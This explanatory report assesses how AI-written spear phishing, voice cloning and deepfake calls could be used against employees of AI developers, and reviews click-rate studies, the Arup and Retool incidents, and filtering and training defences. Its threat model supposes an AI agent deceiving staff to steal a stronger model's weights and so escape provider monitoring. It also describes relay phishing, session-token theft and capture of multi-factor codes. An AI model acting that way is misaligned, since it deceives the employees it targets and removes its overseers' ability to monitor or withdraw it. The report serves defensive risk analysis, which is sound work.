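# AI-generated phishing, voice cloning and impersonation aimed at employees of AI developers

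## What impersonation attacks are and what they must achieve

In an impersonation attack, the attacker tries to get something from a target by posing as someone the target trusts, such as a colleague, a bank or the company's IT desk. The attack can work without any software flaw if the target believes the message long enough to act on it. Language models can now write these messages, and speech and video models can imitate the supposed senders. Employees of AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are unusual targets because some of their accounts could help an attacker reach the trained models. Those who guard these models have to ask whether an AI agent could obtain a model more capable than itself by deceiving an employee.

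### The forms of deception

Phishing means deceiving a person by message into clicking a link, logging in, running software or handing over secrets. *Avoiding Social Engineering and Phishing Attacks*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency CISA, gives the standard example of an email that seems to come from a credit card company, mentions a problem and asks for account details. An attacker can send the same text to thousands of strangers.

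Spear phishing is phishing written for one recipient using facts about that person. An accountant might get an email that names one of her suppliers and an invoice she paid last week. Writing such an email requires research on the recipient, which language models can now do. Several experiments have measured the click rate, the share of recipients who click the link.

Voice phishing uses phone calls or voice messages, with either a human or a synthetic voice. For example, a caller claims to be from the bank's fraud team, and the bank's number appears on the display. CISA points out that internet telephony makes that number easy to forge, and people trust phone calls more than they should.

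Voice cloning uses recordings of a person to synthesise speech that sounds like them. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, warns of a scam in which a stranger phones someone in their grandson's cloned voice, sounding panicked, and says he has wrecked the car, landed in jail and needs money. The stranger makes the clone with a program and a short clip of the grandson's voice, perhaps from something the family posted online.

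A deepfake is synthetic audio or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. *Contextualizing Deepfake Threats to Organizations*, issued by the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA in September 2023, describes a workplace example from May of that year. A product line manager received a WhatsApp invitation to a call with the company's chief executive. The voice sounded like the executive's, and the picture probably matched an image several years old.

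The three agencies distinguish impersonation for money from impersonation for access, and they found impersonation for money far more common in practice. This distinction matters when using public cases to assess the risk of model theft. If a finance clerk wires funds to someone posing as an executive, the incident shows that the imitation was convincing enough, but it does not give the attacker a login.

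### What a login is worth

A credential is anything a system accepts as proof of identity, such as a password, code, key or access token. Many services require a second proof besides the password, which is called multi-factor authentication. After the user logs in, the service issues a session token, a piece of data that keeps the user logged in from page to page. Web browsers usually store the token in a cookie. NIST, the US standards institute, describes such cookies as short-term secrets that last for the session and are "not authenticators". The service has already checked the user's identity, so it treats whoever holds the token as the user. According to SC Media, a trade publication, a thief can copy the cookie into another browser and open the victim's applications. An attacker who cannot defeat a login can therefore let the victim log in and then steal the token.

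Even a small concession can be useful to attackers, and the first victim need not have access to anything important. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) describes a campaign, active since at least 2023, in which attackers pose as senior officials by text and AI-generated voice message. They chat about a subject the victim knows well and move the conversation to an encrypted messaging app almost at once. One of their later requests is for an authentication code, which links their device to the victim's contact list. An earlier FBI notice, from May 2025, explains that the trusted contact details in a captured account can help attackers approach the victim's associates.

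The most valuable thing an attacker might reach through an employee's account at an AI developer is a set of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Most leading developers keep their weights private and let customers use their models through an interface the developer controls.

An AI agent is a model equipped with tools, such as a browser or an email account, that works through a task over many steps. An agent might try to obtain a stronger model's weights because a more capable model would help with almost any long and difficult task, whether the agent is following a person's orders or pursuing a goal that nobody intended it to have. The agent could often pay for access to the stronger model instead, but the provider can monitor its customers, refuse requests, ban accounts and withdraw the model. The provider would lose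 those controls if the agent had its own copy of the weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that when developers publish a model's weights, users can remove the safeguards and run copies on private systems "beyond monitoring". The same would be true of stolen weights, though the thief would still need to find the hardware to run them.

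### How far behind a weaker agent is

A weaker agent is an AI agent less capable than the best models of the developer it targets. It could run on an older model or a rival developer's model. The most important case to address is an agent running on an open-weight model, whose weights are public, because no provider can refuse or monitor its use.

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of overall capability, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The estimate in months is rough because the scores of individual models are uncertain. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model of April 2026 from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores 151.6, while Google's closed Gemini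 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. But the confidence interval for Kimi runs from 148 to 159, which includes Gemini's score.

In July 2026 AISI published a comparison of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models, only on cyber tasks. It estimated that the open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. The lag was longer when the models had to carry an attack through a simulated company network. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading cyber model even when new, so the 4-to-7-month range understates V4-Pro's lag on this test.

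There are reasons to favour the longer estimates. In October 2026 Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry estimated that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on cyber tasks, a result that appears in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it describes its own data as patchy. Measuring the lag in months can also hide a large difference in ability when the leading models have just improved sharply. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in April 2026, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and declined to predict whether open-weight models would repeat them. CAISI, its US government counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release but still "significantly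 less capable" than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes later tested Kimi K3 together and found that it beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

So half a year or somewhat more seems a reasonable working estimate for cyber work in late 2026. Weaker models can still be capable, though. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

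The lag also affects what a theft is worth. If open-weight models match today's best closed models in six or seven months, a thief who steals a released model gains about that much time over someone who waits. An unreleased model would be worth more.

None of these comparisons measures persuasion, and AISI says its results can't be used to draw conclusions about other capabilities. An agent that is half a year behind at breaking into networks may be no worse at writing impersonation messages.

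### Attacks on staff and attacks in a developer's name

Phishing reports that mention OpenAI or Anthropic often describe attackers who use the developer's name to deceive the public or other firms, and who may never access the developer's systems. In an attack on the developer itself, the attacker targets an employee and wants that person's account for the access it gives inside the company.

Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (June 2026) describes attacks that used the names of AI products. Emails posing as ChatGPT asked people to update their payment method and led them to pages that collected card numbers. Attackers sent up to 100,000 of these emails in a single day. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek previewed its V4 model on 24 April, a fake "DeepSeek-V4" page appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub within hours, with an installer that contained information-stealing software. Four days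 later, the fake page ranked above the official one in a Bing search for the model's weights.

From 20 to 22 April 2026, attackers posing as Anthropic emailed people at more than 2,000 organisations, claiming that the recipient's Claude account had broken the rules. An attached "appeal form" led through a series of web pages, the last of which went offline before Microsoft could examine it. Microsoft's analysts infer from shared infrastructure that victims ended up at a Microsoft sign-in page controlled by the attackers, which would capture login tokens. This is relay phishing, in which a fake site passes the victim's login to the real site and keeps the login token that comes back. The technique would work equally well against an AI developer's staff. The victims here worked elsewhere and the attackers only copied Anthropic's logo, although this is the case most easily mistaken for an attack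 on a developer. Microsoft believes that none of the companies impersonated in these campaigns was compromised, so the numbers can't be used to estimate how often a developer's own employees fall for such attacks.

An attack aimed at the public can also reach an AI developer by accident. Engineers at these companies take an interest in their rivals' new models, so one of them could have downloaded the fake DeepSeek installer.

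### The five links

To steal weights by deceiving an employee, an attacker has to get through five links:

1. The attacker convinces an employee.
2. The employee does something that yields a usable credential or session.
3. That account reaches systems that matter.
4. The attacker can copy the weights out.
5. Nobody stops it in time.

The probability that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities that each of the five links holds, given that the earlier ones have held: P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅. To use hypothetical numbers, if the attacker convinces half of the employees and each of the other four links holds one time in ten, the attack succeeds once in 20,000 attempts. If the attacker convinced every employee, it would still succeed only once in 10,000 attempts.

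How easily employees are deceived may depend on what they can access. The easiest to deceive may be those whose accounts give an attacker nothing useful, while the few people who work closely with the model weights may be more careful or have stricter controls on their accounts. A company-wide average click rate describes neither group well.

Messaging more employees helps the attacker at some links and not at others. If one employee in twenty would believe a given message, and each decides independently, then a message to fifty employees convinces at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Sending many messages can therefore make up for mediocre writing. It helps much less against a technical rule that covers everybody. If the company's login system accepts only a proof that a fake site cannot pass on, a relay site gains no more from fifty convinced employees than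 from one. Each extra message also gives someone another chance to report the attempt, and detection, though last in the list, can end the attack at any point.

A victim may also believe the impersonation and still refuse the request. In another May 2023 case, reported by the NSA, FBI and CISA, an employee took a WhatsApp call from a voice that imitated a company executive, then joined a Teams meeting where the screen appeared to show the executive at the office. The connection was poor, and the attacker proposed switching to text. The employee became suspicious only when the attacker pressed for a money transfer, and then broke off contact. An experiment that counted who joined the call would have recorded this failed attack as a success.

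Tests of AI agents also cover only some of the links. AISI compared open and closed models on a simulated company network, using a 32-step attack across about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The attacker starts inside the network, so the test assumes the first two links have succeeded. It has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so it omits the fifth. A high score is evidence of how far an agent can get from a foothold, but a risk estimate that uses it still needs separate figures for the deception, the login and the response.

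## How often AI-written phishing emails succeed

The best evidence on whether an AI agent could convince an employee comes from experiments in which researchers send people harmless phishing emails and count who clicks. Some of these researchers conclude that language models now do as well as human experts, based on a trial with about 25 people in each group. A much larger test on the staff of a German university found that the human expert did considerably better than the model. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the human experts had quite different tasks in the two experiments.

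### The first comparisons

In *Spear Phishing with Large Language Models* (2023), Julian Hazell used language models to write emails to more than 600 members of the UK Parliament, based on facts from Wikipedia. Each email cost a few cents, which showed that personalised text had become cheap. Hazell never sent the emails, so the study did not test whether anyone would believe them.

Heiding, Schneier and colleagues sent phishing emails to 112 people for *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023). Generic phishing emails had click rates of 19–28%, compared with 30–44% for emails written by GPT-4 and 69–79% for those written by human experts. Emails that combined the experts' methods with GPT-4 had click rates of 43–81%, a range so wide that adding GPT-4 could have raised the experts' click rate slightly or lowered it substantially.

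### A tie with the experts

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with newer models. The researchers recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities and randomly assigned them to four groups. The control group got a lightly edited spam email, and another group got an email written by human experts. For the other two groups, an automated tool searched the web for information about each person, compiled a profile and wrote a personalized email with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. In one of these groups, the researchers could correct the tool's work before the email went out.

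The control email had a click rate of 12%. Emails from the experts and from the automated tool each reached 54%, and emails from the tool with human help reached 56%. The tool's profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases, and in 4% it had profiled the wrong person. The researchers found little to correct, and most of their edits to the text changed only a word or two. When they did the whole job by hand for four targets, it took them about 34 minutes each, while the tool did it for about four cents.

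The groups are too small to establish a tie, though. For a click rate p in a group of n people, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The expert group had 24 members, and the published percentages imply 26 in the fully automated group, of whom 14 clicked. That gives a margin of 19 percentage points, so the tool's true click rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 73%. The margin on the difference between the tool and the experts is about 28 points in either direction, so the results are consistent with a tie or a large lead for either side. The trial does show convincingly that the personalised emails beat the control email.

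The experts also had an easier task than the label suggests. They wrote one email for the whole group, about research opportunities and broad enough to suit students of any subject. In 11 of the 24 copies, a formatting mistake turned the rest of the message into one long link, and 8 of those 11 recipients clicked. Of the 13 people who got the email as intended, only 5 (38%) clicked. The researchers suggest that the long link may have caught people's attention, or that a human error made the email look more genuine. With numbers this small, the difference could also be due to chance.

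The volunteers also differed from employees at work. They had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails, and they had given their university and field, which helped the tool find the right person. On the other hand, only 60 of the 101 showed any sign of activity after signing up, so some who didn't click may never have opened the email.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues published the journal version of their study, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, in February 2026. It reports the same click rates for the same 101 people as the earlier version, so it isn't a second confirmation.

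### The staff of a German university

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) tested 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig. A program searched the web for each employee's email address and found public information on 4,010 people. Small open-weight models, running on a single graphics card, then condensed the search results into profiles and wrote an email for each of 3,310 people.

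A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote the emails for another 100 people, chosen at random from those with public information. The researcher had five minutes to read up on each person and two minutes to write each email, and needed almost twelve hours for the whole set. Everyone else got one of two generic emails, either a human-written template from the university's earlier phishing tests or one generated by GPT-4o.

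| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, human-written | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, model-written | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised, model-written | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised, human-written | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The paper gives the model's click rate as 10.0%, or 330 of the 3,310 emails sent. The paper's other rates are based on emails delivered, which would make the click rate 10.4%.

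In a study by Czybik and colleagues, AI personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8 compared with generic emails sent to people who had public information about them. Of the 547 people in that comparison group, 32 (5.9%) clicked. Czybik and colleagues say that personalisation almost triples the click rate, but this overstates the gain because most recipients of the generic emails had no public information about them, and those people clicked less.

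The human expert's lead over the model is too large to be explained by chance. With 99 emails, the 95% confidence interval for the expert's click rate is about 17% to 34%, while the model's is about 9% to 11%. The model's advantage to an attacker is volume. At $0.03 an email, each click cost about 30 cents in computing, whereas each click on the expert's emails took about half an hour of skilled work.

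Several features of the test affected these rates. The university runs phishing exercises regularly and had told its staff that one was coming, which probably lowered the rates. Czybik and colleagues cite a field experiment by Baillon and colleagues in which people who had received no warning clicked more often. The use of small models probably lowered the rates too. However, the university raised the rates by exempting the researchers' mail server from its spam filter, so the test only measures what happens once an email has arrived.

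### Which personal details help

Czybik and colleagues found that people with a large public presence were the least likely to click, even though an attacker can learn more about them. They divided the recipients of the model's emails into three groups by the length of each person's profile. The click rate was 12.7% for people with short profiles, 12.1% for medium profiles and 6.3% for long ones.

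People with longer profiles may have clicked less on the personalized emails because the models wrote them worse ones. When the models had a lot of material, they paraphrased more, dropped specific details and drifted away from the recipient's own subjects. Greater caution is a weaker explanation, because more careful people should also have clicked less on the generic emails. People with longer profiles clicked on those almost as often as people with shorter profiles (5.5% against 6.0%), although these rates come from only 32 clicks in all.

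Research staff at AI developers often have publication lists, recorded talks and personal websites. On these figures, that public presence would seem to protect them, but the protection should shrink as models improve if it comes from a small model's poor handling of long profiles. When Czybik and colleagues tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people, it produced better profiles than their local models had.

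Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, tested simulated phishing emails with four levels of personal detail. They asked 180 working adults in the US about their jobs and had GPT-4o write emails to them from the answers, so the facts it received were correct. At the first level, GPT-4o had only the person's workplace. The second level added their name and job title, the third their responsibilities, and the fourth a co-worker and a project they shared.

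Participants said they would open the link in 31.9% of cases at the lowest level, 36.4% and 36.3% at the middle two, and 43.0% at the highest. Only the highest level differed clearly from the lowest. The figure was 47.3% for emails in which a named sender mentioned the co-worker. These emails were all at the highest level, so the effect of the co-worker's name can't be separated from that of the other details.

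These percentages measure what participants said they would do, not how often they clicked, and participants knew that every email was simulated phishing. The useful results are the comparison between levels and the reasons participants gave. Two thirds of their comments on personal details were favourable and one third unfavourable. The unfavourable comments often concerned wrong or vague details. For example, one participant who doesn't write lesson plans received an email about them.

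An attacker gains more from a few correct facts about someone's current work than from a long biography. Research papers often supply such facts, since they name co-authors and describe a shared project. An AI developer can trim staff pages and organisation charts, but it can do little about the papers unless it stops publishing.

### What "rivals experts" can mean

A third comparison helps explain why the model tied with the experts in one experiment and lost in another. In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) sent 9,129 employees of a large public university test emails that appeared to come from inside the organisation, such as from the recipient's supervisor. GPT-4 and a communications professional wrote emails from the same instructions, and the researchers slightly adjusted the professional's versions so that the sender, subject and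 urgency matched. GPT-4's emails worked as well as the professional's overall, and significantly better when the topic was an upcoming event.

In that experiment, the human and the model each wrote a template for many readers. Results were similar for the generic emails in Braunschweig, at 4.1% for the human template and 3.7% for the model's. These results suggest that language models match competent human writers at writing such templates.

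In the trial with 101 volunteers, the model wrote a new email for each person from a detailed profile, while the experts wrote one email for everybody. The two did equally well, which shows that automated personalisation can make up for whatever the model lacks in skill. In Braunschweig, the human also personalised the emails and got more than twice the model's click rate.

That human lead may partly reflect the choice of models. Czybik and colleagues used models with 3 to 14 billion weights, which were already far weaker than the best open-weight models when the researchers chose them. None of these experiments compared a strong model with an expert who studies each target. All of them used models from 2025 or earlier, while the weaker agent that concerns an AI developer in late 2026 could run on something like GLM-5.3.

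The large gap in overall click rates, 54% against 10%, has more to do with the recipients. Even the control email got 12% of the volunteers to click, compared with about 4% for the generic emails in Braunschweig. The volunteers were expecting emails from strangers, while the university's employees were expecting a phishing test. Click rates also vary a lot between workplaces. Weinz and colleagues, whose work Czybik and colleagues summarise, tested model-written emails in several organisations and saw more than 30% of recipients click, particularly in smaller companies.

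The Braunschweig figures are the better guide to how employees of an AI developer would respond, because they come from people doing their jobs. A tenth is a cautious estimate of the success rate for an open-weight agent that sends each employee one personalised email. A quarter is a prudent planning figure, since a current model may well match what a human expert did in seven minutes. Czybik and colleagues treat the human result as an upper bound for better models, but that bound seems too low, because an attacker who wants model weights could spend days on a single employee, and an agent could exchange several messages with the target before sending a link.

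### From clicks to credentials

After someone clicks a phishing link, they usually still have to type in a password, approve a login or run a file before the attacker gets what they need. The two experiments most often cited as evidence that AI phishing is effective did not test whether people would take this further step. In the volunteer trial, the link led to a survey about the study, and in Braunschweig it led to a page explaining that the email was part of a training exercise.

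The university in the study by Bethany and colleagues was better set up for this because its system recorded separately who opened the email, who clicked, who entered data on the linked page and who reported the message. Student workers were the most likely to click and to enter data. The researchers also questioned 34 employees who had entered data. The main reasons they gave were the apparent sender, the email's relevance to them and its urgency.

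Oest and colleagues, cited by Bethany and colleagues, followed real phishing campaigns from launch to the theft of accounts. They found that at least 7.42% of visitors to the fake pages gave up their credentials and later suffered fraudulent transactions. If the same share applied to people who clicked on the model's emails in Braunschweig, about 0.8% of recipients (one in 130) would lose a credential. At the human expert's click rate, 1.8% (one in 56) would.

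These figures are rough. The victims in that study were mostly customers of the firms that the attackers imitated. An employee who has clicked on a personal message may trust the page it links to more than those victims did, or may become suspicious when the page asks for a password. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, about three quarters of the comments on what an email asked for were negative, and several participants named requests to verify credentials as a sign of phishing.

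Heiding and colleagues needed the same number to estimate how profitable AI phishing is. They found no credible figure in the literature, so they used one from marketing, the median share of visitors to a commercial website who buy something, which is 2.35%. Their finding that automation can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable depends on that figure. The estimate also values a successful attack at $136, which is little guide to what stolen model weights would be worth to a thief.

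An AI developer that tests its own staff should therefore count submitted logins, with a separate count for employees whose accounts could help an attacker reach the model weights. It should also record how long it takes someone to report the email, because an agent that emails more employees is more likely both to succeed and to be discovered. A submitted password is much less useful to an attacker if the login also requires a hardware security key, so the test should check whether the attempt produces a working session.

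### Filtering email

Conventional email filters are good at stopping familiar kinds of phishing before any employee has to judge the message. At the university that Bethany and colleagues studied, the security systems detected 18,693 phishing attempts in 60 days, and 934 (about 5%) got past them and led to an incident.

Personalised emails seem to be much harder for such filters to catch. The Braunschweig university's commercial filter flagged 1 of the 3,949 emails that Czybik and colleagues exposed it to. Each email had its own wording and looked like ordinary academic correspondence. The researchers note that the filter could have caught the campaign through the sender names, which they had reused, but somebody would have had to notice the campaign first. If an attacker writes to only five people, there may be no pattern for the filter to detect.

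A language model can instead check whether each message makes sense. Heiding and colleagues had two models score how suspicious 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones were. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97.25% of the phishing emails and flagged none of the legitimate ones. It caught every AI-written email, and the ones it missed were all conventional phishing from public collections and a researcher's inbox. GPT-4o caught only 15% of the AI-written emails that had gone to the volunteers and wrongly flagged 2 of the 18 legitimate ones.

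In a smaller test, the models did better when asked directly whether an email was suspicious than when asked about its purpose. Most didn't raise more false alarms as a result, but Mistral's began to flag many legitimate emails.

Claude's result is encouraging, but the test was easier than real use. Claude raised no false alarms on the 18 legitimate emails, but a sample that small is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 15%. The university in the study by Bethany and colleagues delivered 30 million emails in 90 days, so even a 1% rate would mean holding back about 300,000 of them. Of the 363 phishing emails, 301 came from the researchers' own tool and a single set of instructions, so Claude may have been recognising one style of writing. The test also did not include an attacker who rewrote emails until they passed, which an agent with access to a similar detector could do.

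Claude often cited the sender's address as a reason for suspecting an email, but the address looks legitimate if the email comes from a colleague's hijacked account. The university in the study by Bethany and colleagues had suffered such an attack shortly before. It affected seven accounts and took staff more than 2,000 hours to deal with.

Cost is less of an obstacle. Heiding and colleagues put the cost of screening at $3 to $9 per 1,000 emails, and an AI developer can use its own strong models. The developer could also limit screening to the few employees with access to the weights, which would reduce false alarms and make it practical for a person to check each one.

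### Training employees

Most large organisations also train their staff to recognise phishing, but the evidence that training works is weaker than its popularity suggests. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health with more than 19,500 employees and ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months. Employees who had recently completed the annual security course fell for the simulations about as often as those who had not. Training employees at the moment they fell for a test email reduced their later failure rate by less than two percentage points.

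Other studies have found larger benefits from training, and Czybik and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. In Braunschweig, 4.1% of recipients clicked on the human-written generic email, compared with 5.3% and 7.0% for similar emails in 2024. They suggest that staff may have become better at spotting such emails, but say that holidays and inactive accounts could also explain the fall. There was no untrained group for comparison. The same trained staff clicked on the model's personalised emails more than twice as often as on the generic one.

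Training people to report suspicious emails may be more useful than training them never to click, because a single report can protect everybody else. Bethany and colleagues cite a 15-month experiment by Lain and colleagues, with more than 14,000 participants at one company, which found that employees can collectively detect phishing and that warnings on suspicious emails made people less likely to fall for them.

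Personalisation may also weaken this defence. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, 37% of the participants who would not open the link in the least personal emails chose to report them. For the most personal emails, this fell to 28%, while the share who would just delete them rose from 14% to 20%. Deleting a phishing email protects the recipient but does not alert the security team to the attack.

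## Cloned voices and faked video calls

An employee on the phone has to decide while the caller waits, and the caller can respond to each doubt as it comes up. Synthetic speech and video let an attacker impersonate a particular colleague on such a call. In the best-known case, an engineering firm lost about HK$200 million after a faked video meeting, but the attackers never obtained a login. There is much less public evidence that a cloned voice can help an attacker get into a company's systems, and it comes mainly from one company's account of a single phone call.

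### How the imitations are made

Software can produce speech in someone else's voice in two ways. Text-to-speech reads typed text aloud. Voice conversion, as *When voices can be cloned* explains, changes how a speaker sounds but keeps the words. Both kinds of system first learn from many speakers how voices differ. They then estimate a new voice's characteristics from a sample and apply them to new sentences.

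Cloning a voice can take very little audio. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) needed only two recordings of each person for *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, and used a commercial service that costs as little as $5 a month. For *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a free, open-source program to make clones that listeners struggled to tell from real speech. No provider can withdraw such a program from a less capable attacker. Anyone who has given a recorded conference talk has already made enough audio public.

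To replace a face in video, software finds the face in each frame, generates the face of the person being impersonated with the same position and expression, and blends it into the picture. Some programs need training on that person beforehand, while others work from a few photographs. The attacker then feeds the altered video into the call in place of the webcam image. A person still sits in front of a camera and supplies the movements, so an AI agent working alone would have to generate those too.

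Recorded fakes are easier to make than live ones because the attacker can throw away bad takes. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) describes regenerating any sentence with audible faults for a listening test. In a live call, the software has a fraction of a second for each frame. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) reports that swapping the face in a ten-minute high-definition video using a single photo took 11 to 12 minutes, though it would have run in real time at a lower resolution.

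A live fake must also respond to whatever the other person asks for. The picture may flicker, the edge of the fake face may show, and the face may look less like the person being imitated when the head turns far to one side or a hand passes in front of it. The usual problem with speech is delay, because a text-to-speech system can't start a reply until a person or program has written it.

### The Arup case

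Arup is a British engineering and design firm with more than 18,000 employees. Kong reports in *‘Everyone looked real’* that in mid-January 2024, a finance employee in its Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in the UK. Dezeen's *Arup victim of multimillion-dollar deepfake video scam in Hong Kong* says the employee was suspicious at first, but the doubts faded during a video conference in which the other participants, all of them fake, looked and sounded like colleagues the employee knew.

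The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that four to six other people were in the meeting. The employee gave a brief self-introduction and had no other chance to speak. The supposed finance chief gave instructions for the payments and ended the meeting abruptly. Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers totalling about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to five local bank accounts. The employee discovered the fraud only when they contacted head office. The police received a report on 29 January, according to HKFP, a Hong Kong news site.

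Police did not name the company, but Arup identified itself in May and confirmed that fake voices and images were used. *A deepfake 'CFO' tricked the British design firm* (Prakash, 2024) quotes an Arup spokesperson as saying that "none of our internal systems were compromised".

Baron Chan, the senior police officer who presented the case, said that the videos were pre-recorded and involved no dialogue with the victim. The Secretary for Security repeated this in June 2024 in the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to the legislature, and added that the attackers sent the rest of their payment instructions by messaging app after the meeting. The abrupt ending therefore had a practical purpose, because a recording can't answer questions. These official accounts contradict the frequent claim that the case proves attackers can fake a live group conversation.

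It is less clear how much of the video was synthetic. Chan told the public broadcaster RTHK (2024) that he believed the attackers had downloaded videos and used AI to add fake voices. They could have put new sound on real footage of executives, which is easier than generating several fake faces. The Standard also reported that the attackers held one-on-one video calls with Hong Kong staff, and no public account explains whether those were live. The police were still investigating when the Secretary for Security gave his reply.

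The same method worked again in May 2024, when a fake finance chief drew an employee of a multinational trading company into a nearly 30-minute video meeting and obtained almost HK$4 million. Police believe the attackers again played altered public videos. The Hong Kong police had received only three deepfake fraud cases since they began counting in 2023, including these two.

For an AI developer, the Arup case is mainly a lesson about the first step of an attack, convincing the employee. A weaker agent would not need to generate live video if it could prepare a recording and keep the meeting short. But the Arup attackers wanted money, and the employee they deceived already had the authority to pay. The closest equivalent at an AI developer would be someone who can grant access or send out files on request. If no single employee can do that for the model weights, an attacker has to obtain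 a credential and then use it.

### A call that gave away a code

Retool, which makes software for building internal business tools, described an attack of that kind in 2023. It says several employees received text messages on 27 August from someone posing as a member of the IT team, about a problem that would affect their healthcare enrolment. The company had recently announced it was moving its logins to Okta, an identity provider, which made the messages more plausible. Almost everyone ignored them, but one employee followed the link and logged in to a fake portal, which also asked for a multi-factor code.

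The attacker then phoned that employee. According to Retool, the caller used a deepfake of a real employee's voice and knew the office floor plan, the names of coworkers and the company's internal processes. The employee grew increasingly suspicious during the call but still read out one more code.

The attacker used that code to add their own device to the employee's Okta account, which let them approve later logins without the employee. Okta also gave the attacker access to the employee's Google account, where an authenticator app had stored copies of the employee's other login codes. The attacker used those codes to get into the company's private network and internal administration tools, and then took over the accounts of 27 customers, all in the cryptocurrency business.

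Retool gives no evidence for its claim that the voice was synthetic. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Looking Back on a Successful Social Engineering Attack* (2025) still describes the attacker as unidentified. Even if the voice was cloned, its effect is hard to separate from that of the caller's inside knowledge. The employee had already logged in to the fake portal before the call, and a skilled caller with the same knowledge might have obtained the last code without a cloned voice.

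The Retool case is still the better model for an attack on an AI developer, because the attacker used one code spoken by an employee to get through several systems to administrator tools. Retool concluded that its staff should use hardware security keys, which give employees no code to read out.

### Attempts that failed

In 2024 employees at several companies spotted attempts to impersonate their executives. LastPass, which makes a password manager, disclosed in April that an employee had received WhatsApp calls, texts and at least one voicemail from someone impersonating its chief executive. The employee found the urgency and the use of WhatsApp suspicious, ignored the messages and told the security team.

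In July, Bloomberg reported that a Ferrari executive had taken a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, and wanted help with a confidential deal. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

The attempt on Wiz, a cloud security company, was closest to what an AI developer might face, because the attackers wanted credentials. Its chief executive, Assaf Rappaport, said in October that dozens of employees had received a voice message in his voice, which the attackers had cloned from a conference talk. Rappaport is nervous when he speaks in public, and his staff noticed that the message didn't sound like his everyday voice.

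We can't estimate from these cases how often such attempts fail, because companies have more reason to publicise attacks their staff stopped than attacks that worked. The cases do show what gave the attackers away, and the sound of the voice was the main clue only at Wiz.

### Whether people can hear the difference

Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 people and recruited 604 listeners online, in two groups. One group of 304 heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without being told that some of the voices might be artificial. When both clips were real recordings of one person, the median listener answered "same" every time. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same person's voice, the median listener answered "same" 83% of the time. For two different people with similar voices, the median listener answered "same" 11% of the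 time, so listeners weren't saying "same" to everything.

The other 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly labelled 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Lavan and colleagues used the same real-or-fake task with different material, asking 50 people to judge 40 real voices and 40 clones, each made from about four minutes of speech. Listeners called 58% of the clones human, against 62% of the real voices. In a second test, which also included more obviously artificial voices, the figures rose to 70% for clones and 72% for real voices. The researchers had removed breaths, hesitations and background noise from all the clips, which probably made the real voices harder to recognise as human.

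The largest and most recent of these tests, Müller and Choong's *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people who played an online listening game with speech from 138 systems. One of the two researchers is affiliated with Resemble AI, which sells voice synthesis.

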